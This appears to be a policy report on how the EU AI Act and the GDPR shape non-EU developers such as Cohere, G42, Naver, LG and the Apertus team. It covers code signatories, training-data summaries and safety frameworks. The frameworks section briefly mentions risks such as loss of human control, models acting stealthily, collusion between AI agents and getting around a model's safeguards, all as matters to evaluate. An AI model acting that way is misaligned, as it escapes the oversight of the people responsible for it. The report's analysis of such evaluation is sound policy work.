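These researchers measured different things. Suppose a shop in Toronto shows every visitor the same privacy policy, which lets only EU residents have their data deleted. It loads advertising trackers for everyone except visitors from Europe. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis would count the shop as having a single policy. Frankenreiter would find that Canadians had gained no right to deletion. Anyone who counted trackers from Toronto would see no change, but the shop might now respond promptly when a Canadian asked for a copy of her data.

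Mahieu and colleagues explain the pattern by cost. Writing a privacy policy is expensive, because lawyers have to find out what the company does with its data, but showing the finished text to more people costs nothing. Answering requests for data needs staff and software, and once a company has them it can answer Canadians' requests cheaply too. But changing how the company uses data can reduce the money it earns from that data. *The New York Times* stopped using behavioural advertising, which relies on tracking what people read and click, for its European readers but did not change how it handled other readers' data.

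So companies changed their documents most widely outside Europe and their procedures to some extent, but they mostly limited enforceable rights and changes to profitable practices to Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung judged the GDPR's de facto effect to be strong, but later evidence supports that only for documents. They also concluded tentatively that much of the effect came from features peculiar to data protection law.

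### Adequacy decisions

The GDPR also spread through other countries' laws, partly because the EU makes it easier to send personal data to countries with similar protections. European law restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU. But if the European Commission issues an adequacy decision, which finds that a country protects data about as well as the EU does, companies can send data there without special contracts or other safeguards. This benefits the country's whole economy, so its government has a reason to meet European standards even if individual companies would rather not.

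Canada's federal privacy law took effect in January 2001. According to Mahieu and colleagues, the hope of an adequacy decision from the European Commission was a main concern in drafting it. The Commission granted the decision in December 2001.

Japan received its adequacy decision from the EU in January 2019. Japanese law was weaker than the GDPR in several respects, and Japan closed the gaps with supplementary rules for data transferred from the EU. Under these rules, companies have to treat information about a European's sexual orientation or trade union membership as sensitive, and they face tighter limits on sending European data on to other countries. Japan's regulator can enforce the rules, but they did not give Japanese customers the same protection. Pinterest made roughly the same distinction between Europeans and others in its privacy policy. Japan later extended at least one of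 the rules to everybody, so since 2022 people in Japan have been able to ask for data that a company intends to delete within six months.

The EU had to bargain for this result, and Japan recognised European law as adequate in return. *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz, 2019) questions the common view that the EU imposes its privacy rules through market power alone, and Japan's case supports that doubt.

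The decision on South Korea took until December 2021 and required a deeper change. Korea already had a strict privacy law, but several bodies shared enforcement, and the European Commission wanted an independent regulator with real powers. In 2020 Korea amended the law and turned its Personal Information Protection Commission into such a regulator. The reform protects Koreans as well as Europeans. Korea also had domestic reasons for it, including a wish to make data easier for businesses to use.

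Swift's *The GDPR at five* counts more than 40 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America that passed data protection laws in the GDPR's first five years. That is a much lower bar than counting only countries that passed laws because of the GDPR. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung claimed a de jure Brussels effect in only "more than five countries". They thought most of the legal spread came from countries finding the EU's law an appealing model to copy.

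### What carries over to AI models

The AI Act resembles the GDPR in its reach and its fines, but some of the differences matter more to a model developer.

| | GDPR | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Almost any organisation that handles personal data from the EU | Providers of models on the EU market |
| Largest fine | 4 percent of turnover or €20 million | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
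| Main enforcer | National data protection authorities | The AI Office |
| Reward for a country with equivalent law | Adequacy decision | None |
| How a company can treat Europeans separately | Show them a different page or load fewer trackers | Limit their access, add filters or train another model |
| What happens after withdrawal | The service stops | A hosted service stops, but copies of open weights remain in use |

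The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions, so other countries have less reason to copy it into their own law. South Korea's AI Basic Act resembles the EU's law, but Korean developers get no exemption in Europe as a result. If the National Assembly lowered its threshold for safety duties to the EU's level, Korean developers that crossed it would have more duties at home and the same ones in Europe. Korean legislators may still copy European rules because they think them sensible, but doing so wouldn't give their companies easier access to the European market. Korea's existing adequacy decision under the GDPR makes it simpler to send European users' chat records to Seoul, but it has no bearing on the AI Act.

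Enforcement could be more intense under the AI Act than it was under the GDPR. The GDPR covered millions of websites, and most owners could reasonably assume that no regulator would look at theirs. There are far fewer general-purpose models, and the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies within a month of gaining its powers. If Mahieu and colleagues are right that the expectation of enforcement drives compliance, model developers should respond more strongly than the average website did. But companies' behaviour in the months around May 2018 was a poor guide to what they did later, so a developer that published its documents in August 2026 may not keep them up to date.

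The news sites are the best guide to what developers with little business in Europe will do. Sarvam, for example, could reasonably decide that a few European users did not justify the legal fees. The privacy policies suggest that developers that stay will more readily give customers elsewhere the same documents than the same rights. The equivalent of Pinterest's clause would be a contract in which Cohere promised technical information about its models only to customers in the EU. But like the dating sites, Cohere has customers who worry about confidential data, and it might offer strict terms everywhere because those businesses want them.

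The difference between websites and AI models matters most for predicting whether companies' practices will spread. A website can load a tracker for a visitor in Chicago and leave it out for one in Madrid, but a developer can't easily vary a model's training data by country. If a developer leaves out web pages whose owners object to data mining, as the AI Act's copyright duty requires, users in Jakarta also get a model trained without those pages, unless the developer pays to train a second one. Profitable practices were the hardest thing to change outside Europe under the GDPR, but the practices that shape AI training could spread further than anything except documents.

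This applies only to choices a developer makes during training. Filters on a chatbot's answers, limits on who may use a feature and incident reporting are as easy to vary by country as a cookie banner.

The GDPR's history has no equivalent to the release of open weights. The *Chicago Tribune* could block European readers because its articles stayed on its own servers, but LG can't recall the copies of K-EXAONE 2.0 that people in Europe have already downloaded.

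## Developers that comply with the EU rules

For a developer below the safety threshold, complying with the AI Act is mostly paperwork: a copyright policy, a training-content summary and, depending on the licence, technical documentation and a European representative. Some developers also sign the voluntary Code of Practice. Outsiders can see only part of this, and what they can see is limited evidence of compliance.

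| Evidence | Where to look | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature to the Code | The Commission's website | The developer has promised to follow the Code | Whether it keeps the promise |
| Training-content summary | The model's page or the developer's website | The developer has at least attempted a duty that no licence removes | Whether the contents are true and complete |
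| Copyright policy | Sometimes the developer's website | How the developer means to treat opt-outs | Whether the training data match the policy |
| Authorised representative | A field near the top of the training-content summary | The AI Office has somebody in the EU to write to | Everything about the model itself |
| Documentation for downstream firms | The developer's website, or on request | Companies can get technical information before they build on the model | Whether the fuller version for regulators exists |

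### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer that signs and follows it can show compliance with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other methods. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. Until August 2026, the AI Office gave the benefit of the doubt to signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment. However, the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

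Under the transparency chapter, a signatory documents each model when it places the model on the market, keeps old versions of the documentation for ten years after that date, and publishes a contact address. It gives part of this information to companies that build on the model without being asked, and normally answers their further questions within 14 days. The AI Office receives the documentation only on request.

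The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* specifies which information about a model each recipient gets. For example, a Dutch company that builds a chatbot on a Korean developer's model under an ordinary commercial licence would learn the model's architecture, its rough size, the hardware it needs and how the developer cleaned the training data. The company would not learn the training compute, which the AI Office can demand to two significant figures. Even with complete documentation, it could not tell whether the model was above the safety threshold. These documentation rules do not apply to developers of open-source models below the threshold.

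The copyright chapter applies to them in full. Under the text the European Commission adopted, a signatory puts its copyright policy in a single document and makes particular staff responsible for it. Its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, must not get around paywalls and must skip sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, large-scale pirates. They must also obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner says what crawlers may collect, and other widely accepted machine-readable opt-outs. The Commission began consulting in December 2025 on which other opt-outs should count (SCL, 2025). Signatories also promise to guard against their models reproducing protected text and to give rights holders a way to complain.

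The Code requires signatories to publish information about their crawlers but only encourages them to publish a summary of their copyright policy. A developer may therefore have a policy that outsiders can't find.

The promises about crawling leave a larger gap. They cover only crawlers that the developer runs or that others run on its behalf. Many developers also train on pages that somebody else collected years ago, often from the archive of the non-profit Common Crawl. The chapter adds no commitments for those pages, which remain subject to EU copyright law. A developer could keep all its promises about crawlers and still train on articles whose publishers have since opted out.

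The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists ten commitments that the safety and security chapter adds for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer would first adopt a framework for managing systemic risks. For each model, it would then identify the risks, write scenarios for them, run evaluations, and decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable by criteria it had set. It would send the AI Office a report before placing the model on the market, then monitor the model and report serious incidents.

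A Korean developer that crossed the threshold would also have to protect its model's weights from theft, but the Code waives that commitment if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download. The developer could therefore skip the Code's security measures if its model still trailed the best open-weight models.

### Who has signed

In *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, Kroet reported the first signatories on 1 August 2025. The number rose to 28 by April 2026 and fell to 21 by September. The American company xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

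| Home country | Full signatories, September 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, WRITER | 8 |
| France | LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Pleias | 3 |
| Italy | Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb | 3 |
| Germany | Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs | 2 |
| Netherlands | Dweve | 1 |
| Canada | Cohere | 1 |
| Israel | Bria AI | 1 |
| Unclear | AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo | 2 |

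The Commission names the signatories but not their countries, and too little is known about the last two companies to say with confidence where they are based. Fastweb is Italian but belongs to Swisscom, the Swiss telecoms company. Cohere and Bria, which makes image generators, are therefore the only signatories clearly from middle powers outside the EU.

The fall from 28 to 21 names probably doesn't reflect a retreat from the Code. Eight names on the list the European Commission showed in April were missing in September: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta was new. None of the eight is known for building large models, and every well-known developer on the April list was still there in September. The Commission gave no reason for the changes, but some of the eight may never have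 had a model covered by the Code.

Developers that have not signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice include LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver, Sakana AI, TII, G42, Sarvam, AI Singapore, AI21 Labs and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus.

This doesn't show that any of them is breaking the law. The Code is voluntary, has no deadline for signing, and is only one way to demonstrate compliance. The American company Meta refused to sign any of it and still has to obey the Act. Signing would also do little for some of these developers. If K-EXAONE 2.0 qualifies for the open-source exemption, as it seems to, LG would get nothing for that model from the transparency or safety chapters. That leaves the copyright chapter, and LG can write a copyright policy without signing.

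### Who has published a usable summary

The training-content summary is a better test than the signature, because it is compulsory and public. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a developer gives the size of its training data within one of three very broad ranges, names the large public datasets it used, and describes its user data and synthetic data. It also lists the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content scraped, or for a small company the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains. Developers can give much less detail about licensed data, and they do not have to reveal the exact mix of their training data. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but it will not check whether a particular book or article was in the data.

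Developers leave out the domain list, which a newspaper in Warsaw would want to see. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but did not say which of its many dated versions they had used, so a publisher could not check whether its pages were included.

The number of published training data summaries has risen quickly. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) could review only five, none from a leading laboratory. Four passed, including the one for Apertus, and Microsoft's failed. The lab's count rose from 39 summaries in August to 80 by early December, when another 46 models apparently lacked one. Part of the increase comes from summaries for old Microsoft models, but Chinese developers also published more. In August the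 lab could find a summary from only one of them, MiniMax, and by December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The AI Office sent its first formal requests between the two counts. These may have prompted some of the new summaries, but the recipients' names are secret, so the timing is the only evidence of a link.

The quality of the summaries has improved much less. Of the 64 that the AI Accountability Lab had graded by December, 11 scored B+ or better for usefulness. Four of the 11 came from middle-power developers outside the EU.

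| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| FIBO | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Command A+ | Cohere | C | C |

A summary is easier for Bria to write than for most developers. Bria advertises that it trains on licensed pictures, and the template requires little detail about licensed data. Even so, its newer model, FIBO 1.5, is among the 46 models without a summary.

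All 46 come from companies that signed the Code. But the signatories include the companies that release the most models, and the lab may have looked hardest at those that had promised to comply, so this doesn't show that signing makes developers careless. Still, a signature is not evidence that a summary exists.

The audit lists no developer from South Korea, Japan, the UAE, India or Singapore, either as having published a summary or as missing one. It therefore doesn't show whether LG and SK Telecom have written the summaries they very probably owe for the models they put on Hugging Face this year. K2-Horizon's developers in Abu Dhabi published the model's pre-training data, which would help a researcher far more than a summary, but the Act still requires a summary if the model is on the EU market.

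### Apertus

Apertus is the clearest example of a middle-power model built with the AI Act in mind. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus* that they chose their data filters to make the models comply with the Act's data provisions and similar rules elsewhere.

The developers first removed data from websites that had opted out of AI crawling. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to two large collections of web pages, then took the top million English domains and the top million in other languages. For every site they could still reach, they checked whether its robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. If it did, they deleted the blocked pages from the entire archive, which covers 2013 to 2024. A newspaper that first blocked AI crawlers in 2024 therefore had its articles from 2015 removed as well. This removed about 8 percent of the English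 tokens and 4 percent of those in other languages.

Next, they replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, except in mathematical text and code, where the software made too many false matches. In each of nine languages, they removed the 5 percent of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. They kept only permissively licensed code, and filtered the later training data by licence too.

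They also changed the training method to stop the model from memorising text. With a technique called Goldfish loss, the training software ignores some of the tokens in each passage, so the model is never trained to reproduce the whole passage word for word. To test it, the team planted extracts from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, in the training data and repeated them up to 128 times. The technique strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of the extracts repeated most often. It also meant that the model did not learn directly from about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens, or 2 percent.

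The Apertus team's handling of opt-outs is in one respect stricter than the Code, which the Swiss institutions have not signed. The Code's promises concern crawlers when they visit a site, whereas the team applied later opt-outs to pages that others had collected long before. But the team kept the pages of any site whose robots.txt file it could not retrieve, and its filter for personal data does not look for names or phone numbers.

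In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), all of whom also worked on Apertus, tried to measure whether excluding opted-out pages makes a model worse. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the opted-out pages and one without. On ten general tests, the model trained without those pages averaged 42.8 and the other 42.5.

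That tiny advantage comes entirely from one test of common-sense reasoning, on which the compliant model scored 5.3 points higher. On the other nine tests together, it scored about 0.3 points lower. These results suggest no measurable difference in general knowledge. In narrower areas, the compliant model was worse at facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and at resisting deliberately misleading claims. In a separate experiment, adding medical sites back to the training data late in training improved medical knowledge.

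Fan and colleagues then also removed 1,158 news publishers, and the average barely changed, at 42.6. One reason is that other websites copy the news. The original filtering, which honoured the opt-out of *The New York Times*, reduced the share of documents containing a 50-word passage also found in the newspaper by only about a quarter, from 0.354 percent to 0.267 percent. Developers therefore lose little by complying with opt-outs, which give publishers only limited protection.

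These models were small and had short training runs. A model the size of Apertus 70B can learn more from rare sources, so it may have lost more. The number of opt-outs has also grown since 2023, so a team that repeated the exercise today would probably have to delete more than 8 percent.

The Swiss team's training-content summary is dated 1 September 2025, the day before the model's release and eleven months before the AI Office could impose fines. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus* (2026) scores the summary at 92.9 percent for transparency and 97.1 percent for usefulness. Its faults are mostly small, such as omitting which EU languages the data include. The team also released its training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts for rebuilding the data. An outsider with enough computing power could therefore check the summary, which is impossible for most of the other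 79.

The AI Act very likely shaped at least the model's documents and probably its data, although the universities might have honoured opt-outs anyway. The technical report names the Act as a reason for the filters, and the summary follows an EU template that no Swiss rule required. But EPFL's original announcement, *Apertus*, presents the model as built for the public good, with compliance as a founding principle, and the team had lawyers assess its use of data under Swiss law. Users outside Europe also got the filtered version, which Bradford's theory would not have predicted from a consortium with so little European revenue to protect.

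### Cohere

Cohere has much more to lose in Europe. In April 2026 it announced an alliance with Aleph Alpha, which Fortune (2026) describes as a strategic partnership and The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* describes as an acquisition. "Acquisition" fits the reported terms better, since Cohere's shareholders would get 90 percent of the combined company, according to a Handelsblatt report cited by The Logic. The Decoder puts the company's value at about $20 billion. The Schwarz Group, Lidl's German owner, is investing $600 million and supplying cloud infrastructure, and the German and Canadian governments support the deal.

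The combined company is selling "sovereign AI" to governments and regulated industries. Those customers are unlikely to buy from a supplier that is in trouble with the AI Office, so Cohere would lose much more than the fine if it were caught breaking the rules. Cohere (2026) calls Europe a "critical market and strategic priority", and the company takes part in the task force of signatories that the AI Office chairs. It has also signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which Meta signed too despite refusing to sign the code for general-purpose models.

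Cohere has a better record of signing commitments than of publishing the required documents. Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026) covers the company's newest large model, which reached the EU market on 20 May 2026. The summary is marked as version 1 and dated 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. It was due on the day of release, so Cohere apparently published it ten weeks late, and the date suggests that the approach of enforcement prompted the company to act.

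Where the form requires the most relevant domain names, Cohere lists only kinds of content, such as educational and government material. It names Common Crawl but not the version. Cohere says its policy is to require crawlers to respect robots.txt. It also says it collected some web data with a crawler it no longer uses, before the Act's duties for model providers began in August 2025. It doesn't say why it retired the crawler, and it now also obtains data from third parties that may run their own crawlers. Cohere's German partner, Aleph Alpha, could help with the form, since its summary for its model Kolibri-1 earned an A+ for transparency.

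The summary names Cohere Germany GmbH as the provider and marks the field for an authorised representative "n/a", which is consistent because a company established in the EU does not need one. But Cohere's own documentation for the same model names Cohere Inc., the Canadian parent, as the provider. If that is right, Cohere Inc. needs a representative unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption. Command A+ probably does, because it is available under Apache 2.0 and, with 25 billion active parameters, would need about 67 trillion training tokens to reach the safety threshold. Cohere may well not need a representative in either case, but it should settle which company the AI Office should write to.

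Cohere lists two other small models, Tiny Aya Base and North Micro Vision Instruct, as having no summary, along with North Mini Code 1.0. On the public evidence, Cohere complies in part, having taken the visible steps for its main product but done rather less for its other models.

Cohere's technical documentation is more encouraging. The public page for Command A+ has entries for the provider's name, release date, model dependencies, architecture, input and output types, size, distribution and required hardware. Nearly all of these are headings on the Commission's form. The page gives the exact number of parameters, whereas the form gives downstream companies only a range. People outside the EU can read the page too. Given the model's licence, Cohere probably did not have to produce it even for Europeans, so it may be a small example of the Brussels effect Bradford described. However, ordinary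 documentation pages contain many of the same entries, so the Act may have had little influence on this one.

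## Developers that adopt safety frameworks they are not obliged to adopt

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The AI Act requires one only for models above its safety threshold, which no model from a middle power is known to have reached. G42, Naver and Cohere have published frameworks anyway, and LG AI Research has built its own safety system. These documents matter most if they could stop a release, so the key details are which tests the developer runs, what result would block the release and who decides.

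### What companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's list includes five companies from middle powers outside the EU: Cohere, G42, TII, Naver and Samsung Electronics. Four American and Chinese companies joined later. LG, SK Telecom, Upstage, Sakana AI, Sarvam and AI21 Labs are not among the 20.

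AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments, in which each company promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable unless the company reduced them, and give specific examples. It would also explain the company's safeguards and what the company would do if a model crossed a threshold. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model at all. It would publicly explain any later change to its approach.

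The pledge covers only frontier models, defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". No middle-power developer outside the EU has such a model today, so a signatory among them can release its newest model without testing it and still comply. The pledge also requires less of a developer the further it falls behind the frontier.

A fixed standard would avoid this problem, since a model does not become safer when an American one overtakes it. METR, an American non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, offers such a standard in its *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers behind the leaders. Under the template, a developer can skip the more thorough tests if its model meets three conditions. The model must be less capable than the frontier models of a chosen date, such as early 2024. It must score well below those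 models and human experts on cheap tests of dangerous capabilities. And its developer must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data. The best Korean models of 2026 are well behind today's leaders but would almost certainly fail the first condition.

### Who published a framework

| Signatory | Framework | Date | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 17 June 2024 | Version 2.0, 7 July 2026 |
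| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | None on METR's list |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 11 February 2025 | None on METR's list |
| Samsung Electronics | For AI that runs on its devices | After the Seoul summit | None on METR's list |
| TII | None on METR's list | | |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed G42, Cohere and Naver among the developers with published safety frameworks in December 2025. G42 published its framework four days before the French summit opened and Cohere published during it, so the summit deadline very probably determined when both acted. Naver published only four weeks after the Seoul summit.

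TII missed the deadline, as did Mistral and several Chinese companies. TII could argue that it had no frontier model to write about, but Cohere could have argued the same. TII has faced no obvious penalty.

American companies revise their frameworks more often than companies elsewhere. METR's list showed updates to four of the twelve published frameworks, all four by American companies. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*. A company may revise its framework often because it is learning from its tests, or because it is relaxing promises that have become inconvenient.

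### What the frameworks test for

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve frameworks for nine elements. The table compares the three middle-power frameworks with version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force when METR made the comparison. Naver's column describes the 2024 version of its framework.

| | Anthropic | G42 | Naver | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
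| Main dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Biological weapons; cyberattacks | Loss of human control; misuse, such as making biochemical weapons | Malware; child sexual exploitation; discrimination; insecure code |
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Timetable for evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
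| Conditions for stopping a release | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for stopping development | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Elements present, out of nine | 9 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Naver and Cohere therefore lacked capability thresholds, although setting them was a central promise at Seoul. The count shows only whether a company addresses a subject, so a vague promise to stop counts as much as a precise one.

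### G42's thresholds

G42's framework is the closest to the American approach. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required safeguards for each dangerous capability once a model had it. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as science undergraduates, make and use a weapon of mass destruction. G42's biological threshold is similar. A model crosses it by enabling someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or by helping design new weapons that could do far more damage.

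G42 ties its thresholds to two four-level scales. One covers safeguards against misuse and rises from basic measures to real-time monitoring, filtering of users' requests, and then phased release with adversarial testing. The other covers protection against theft of the model's weights and rises from almost no protection to encryption and access controls that need several people's approval. G42 describes only models at the lowest security level as candidates for open-source release. This could come to restrict the company, which has backed openly released Arabic models.

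The company left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as automated AI research. It listed autonomous operation and manipulation as possible later additions. It also set a single biological threshold, whereas Anthropic had two, the higher one for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Leaving out automated AI research is reasonable for a developer far behind the leaders, because its models are unlikely to speed up research that better models already assist. The omission of chemical weapons is harder to understand, since a fairly weak model might still help someone make a known poison.

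G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees compliance, safety procedures and incident response. According to Aletihad, its four members are the company's chief responsible AI officer, head of technology risk, general counsel and head of responsible AI. All four work for the company whose releases they would have to stop. G42 also promised internal audits, a yearly external review and a transparency report.

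G42 published a *Responsible AI Transparency Report* that covers its safety framework. The contents page lists the framework on page 22 and the next topic on page 23, so the framework gets about a page, which leaves little room to show how any model performed against the biological and cyber thresholds.

### Cohere's bright line

Cohere (2025) rejects the approach that G42 borrowed, arguing that research on catastrophic risks is too immature to support thresholds. It says that studies of biological weapons, for example, cover access to information but not the other steps an attacker must take, and don't systematically compare language models with an ordinary internet search. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

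Cohere rates the risks of a model by how likely and how severe they are when a business uses it. It rates discrimination by a tool that summarises job applications as both likely and severe. It rates malware as severe but unlikely, because employers restrict what their staff can do with company software. It says the same model would have a different risk profile in a public chatbot.

Cohere's argument about biological weapons had some merit, but the leading companies had already begun to address the problem it raised. METR describes trials in which Anthropic assessed how much a model helped novices, and OpenAI defined its threshold as help beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. Cohere could have run a cheaper version of such tests. Its argument about context is also weaker for models like Command A+, which anyone can download and use without an employer's controls.

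Under Cohere's release rule, which it calls its "bright line", a new model is acceptable if tests show no significant regressions from the models the company has already launched. The rule is easy to apply and catches a model that has become more toxic or easier to manipulate. But it can miss a model that has become more dangerous because it is more capable. Suppose the old model and the new one each refuse 95 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. The new model passes, even if its five answers would work and the old model's would not. A series of declines could also pass if each was too small to count as significant.

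Cohere's chief executive has delegated the final decision on a release to the chief scientist, who decides based on a last round of evaluations. Outside firms test the security of major releases by trying to break in, and outsiders sometimes take part in red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. When customers run a model privately, Cohere cannot see how they use it, so the customers have to monitor its use themselves.

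Cohere's safety framework could become a legal problem because the company has signed the EU's entire Code of Practice. For models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Code requires measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Cohere's framework has no such tiers, so the company would have to write them if Command A turned out to be above the threshold, or before releasing a larger model in Europe.

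### How Naver changed its mind

Naver's first framework, the *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), was the most ambitious of the three in its treatment of loss of control, which it defined as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". Naver aimed to evaluate its most capable systems for this risk every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. The framework suggested measuring the increase by training compute, but did not say what evaluation result would be alarming.

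For misuse, Naver sorted systems by their purpose and by how much they needed safeguards.

| | Little need for safeguards | Great need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release and monitor | Withhold until safeguards are in place |
| Special purpose | Release to authorised users only | Do not release |

A working group decided which problems to send to the board of directors or its risk management committee, which had the authority to make the final decision. On paper, this arrangement was stronger than Cohere's, because directors are less exposed to pressure to launch than a chief scientist is.

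NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) replaced nearly all of this except the board's role. The company now assesses services instead of models. It asks whether a service could harm users, other members of society or the wider AI ecosystem, and whether the harm would be to life and safety, economic value or fair treatment. A service in a sensitive field with a high potential impact needs an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards. NAVER still checks whether a service meets its safety standards, but it has dropped the quarterly evaluations, the loss-of-control category and the rule that some systems should not be released.

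Naver gives three reasons for the new approach: it is putting AI into more of its services, those services now combine several models, and South Korea's AI Basic Act has taken effect. The first two are sensible, because a shopping assistant that can spend a user's money carries risks that nobody would find by testing its language model alone. But under the Seoul text, a company should give reasons when it changes its approach, and Naver doesn't explain why it stopped listing loss of control even though the same document describes AI agents that reason and act for themselves.

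The new version also takes its definition of a sensitive field directly from the AI Basic Act, so a framework that began as an international pledge now partly serves to help Naver comply with Korean law. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Naver presented the new version at a forum on AI safety in Seoul. The first version was aimed at a wider audience, at least according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*.

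After this revision, none of the three frameworks has a test for loss of control. Some American developers cover it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, tracks whether a model can act stealthily and is aware of its situation.

### How independent raters scored them

The most detailed rating comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored zero on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 percent on one it met to the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

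| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Median of 12 companies | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

All the companies score low because the standard is deliberately demanding. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score only 54 percent.

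G42 came third in SaferAI's ranking, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, and the criteria come from SaferAI's earlier work on risk management. The ranking may be honest, but it is not wholly independent. METR also advised G42, so the same caution applies to METR's finding that the framework contains all nine elements.

G42's rank also depends on governance, the category that covers committees, audits and reporting. Without it, G42 would average about 20 percent on the other three categories and fall to fifth place, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at about 23 percent. A company can describe a good committee structure without knowing how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so the governance score is the least informative about the models.

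The ratings assess companies' promises rather than their conduct, so a company could break detailed promises and still score well, while careful testing would not prevent a low score if the company published little. Naver has since replaced the framework that was rated.

Weak frameworks also exist outside middle powers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the frameworks of five leading American developers have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker. But Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models than middle-power developers, so their tests are more likely to find something.

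### LG's own list of risks

LG AI Research did not sign the Seoul commitments. Its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) describes the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy, which covers 226 risks. LG built the taxonomy because it thought international standards could miss the laws, culture and history of countries outside the West.

LG's taxonomy has four parts. The first covers threats to life, dignity and basic rights, and is based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and later human rights covenants. The second covers threats to social order, such as disinformation and incitement to religious or ideological conflict, and draws on academic research and international guidelines. The other two cover matters specific to Korea and future risks. The newer threats LG includes are collusion between AI agents and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, among others. Another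 main source for the taxonomy is UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 countries adopted.

LG's list of 226 subjects is much wider than G42's, but it serves a different purpose. G42 checks whether a model has gained a capability that would require stronger protection, while LG checks whether the model gives an unacceptable answer on any of the listed subjects. LG's approach suits a company that is putting a chatbot into Korean offices, where a defamatory or discriminatory answer is far more likely than help with a biological weapon.

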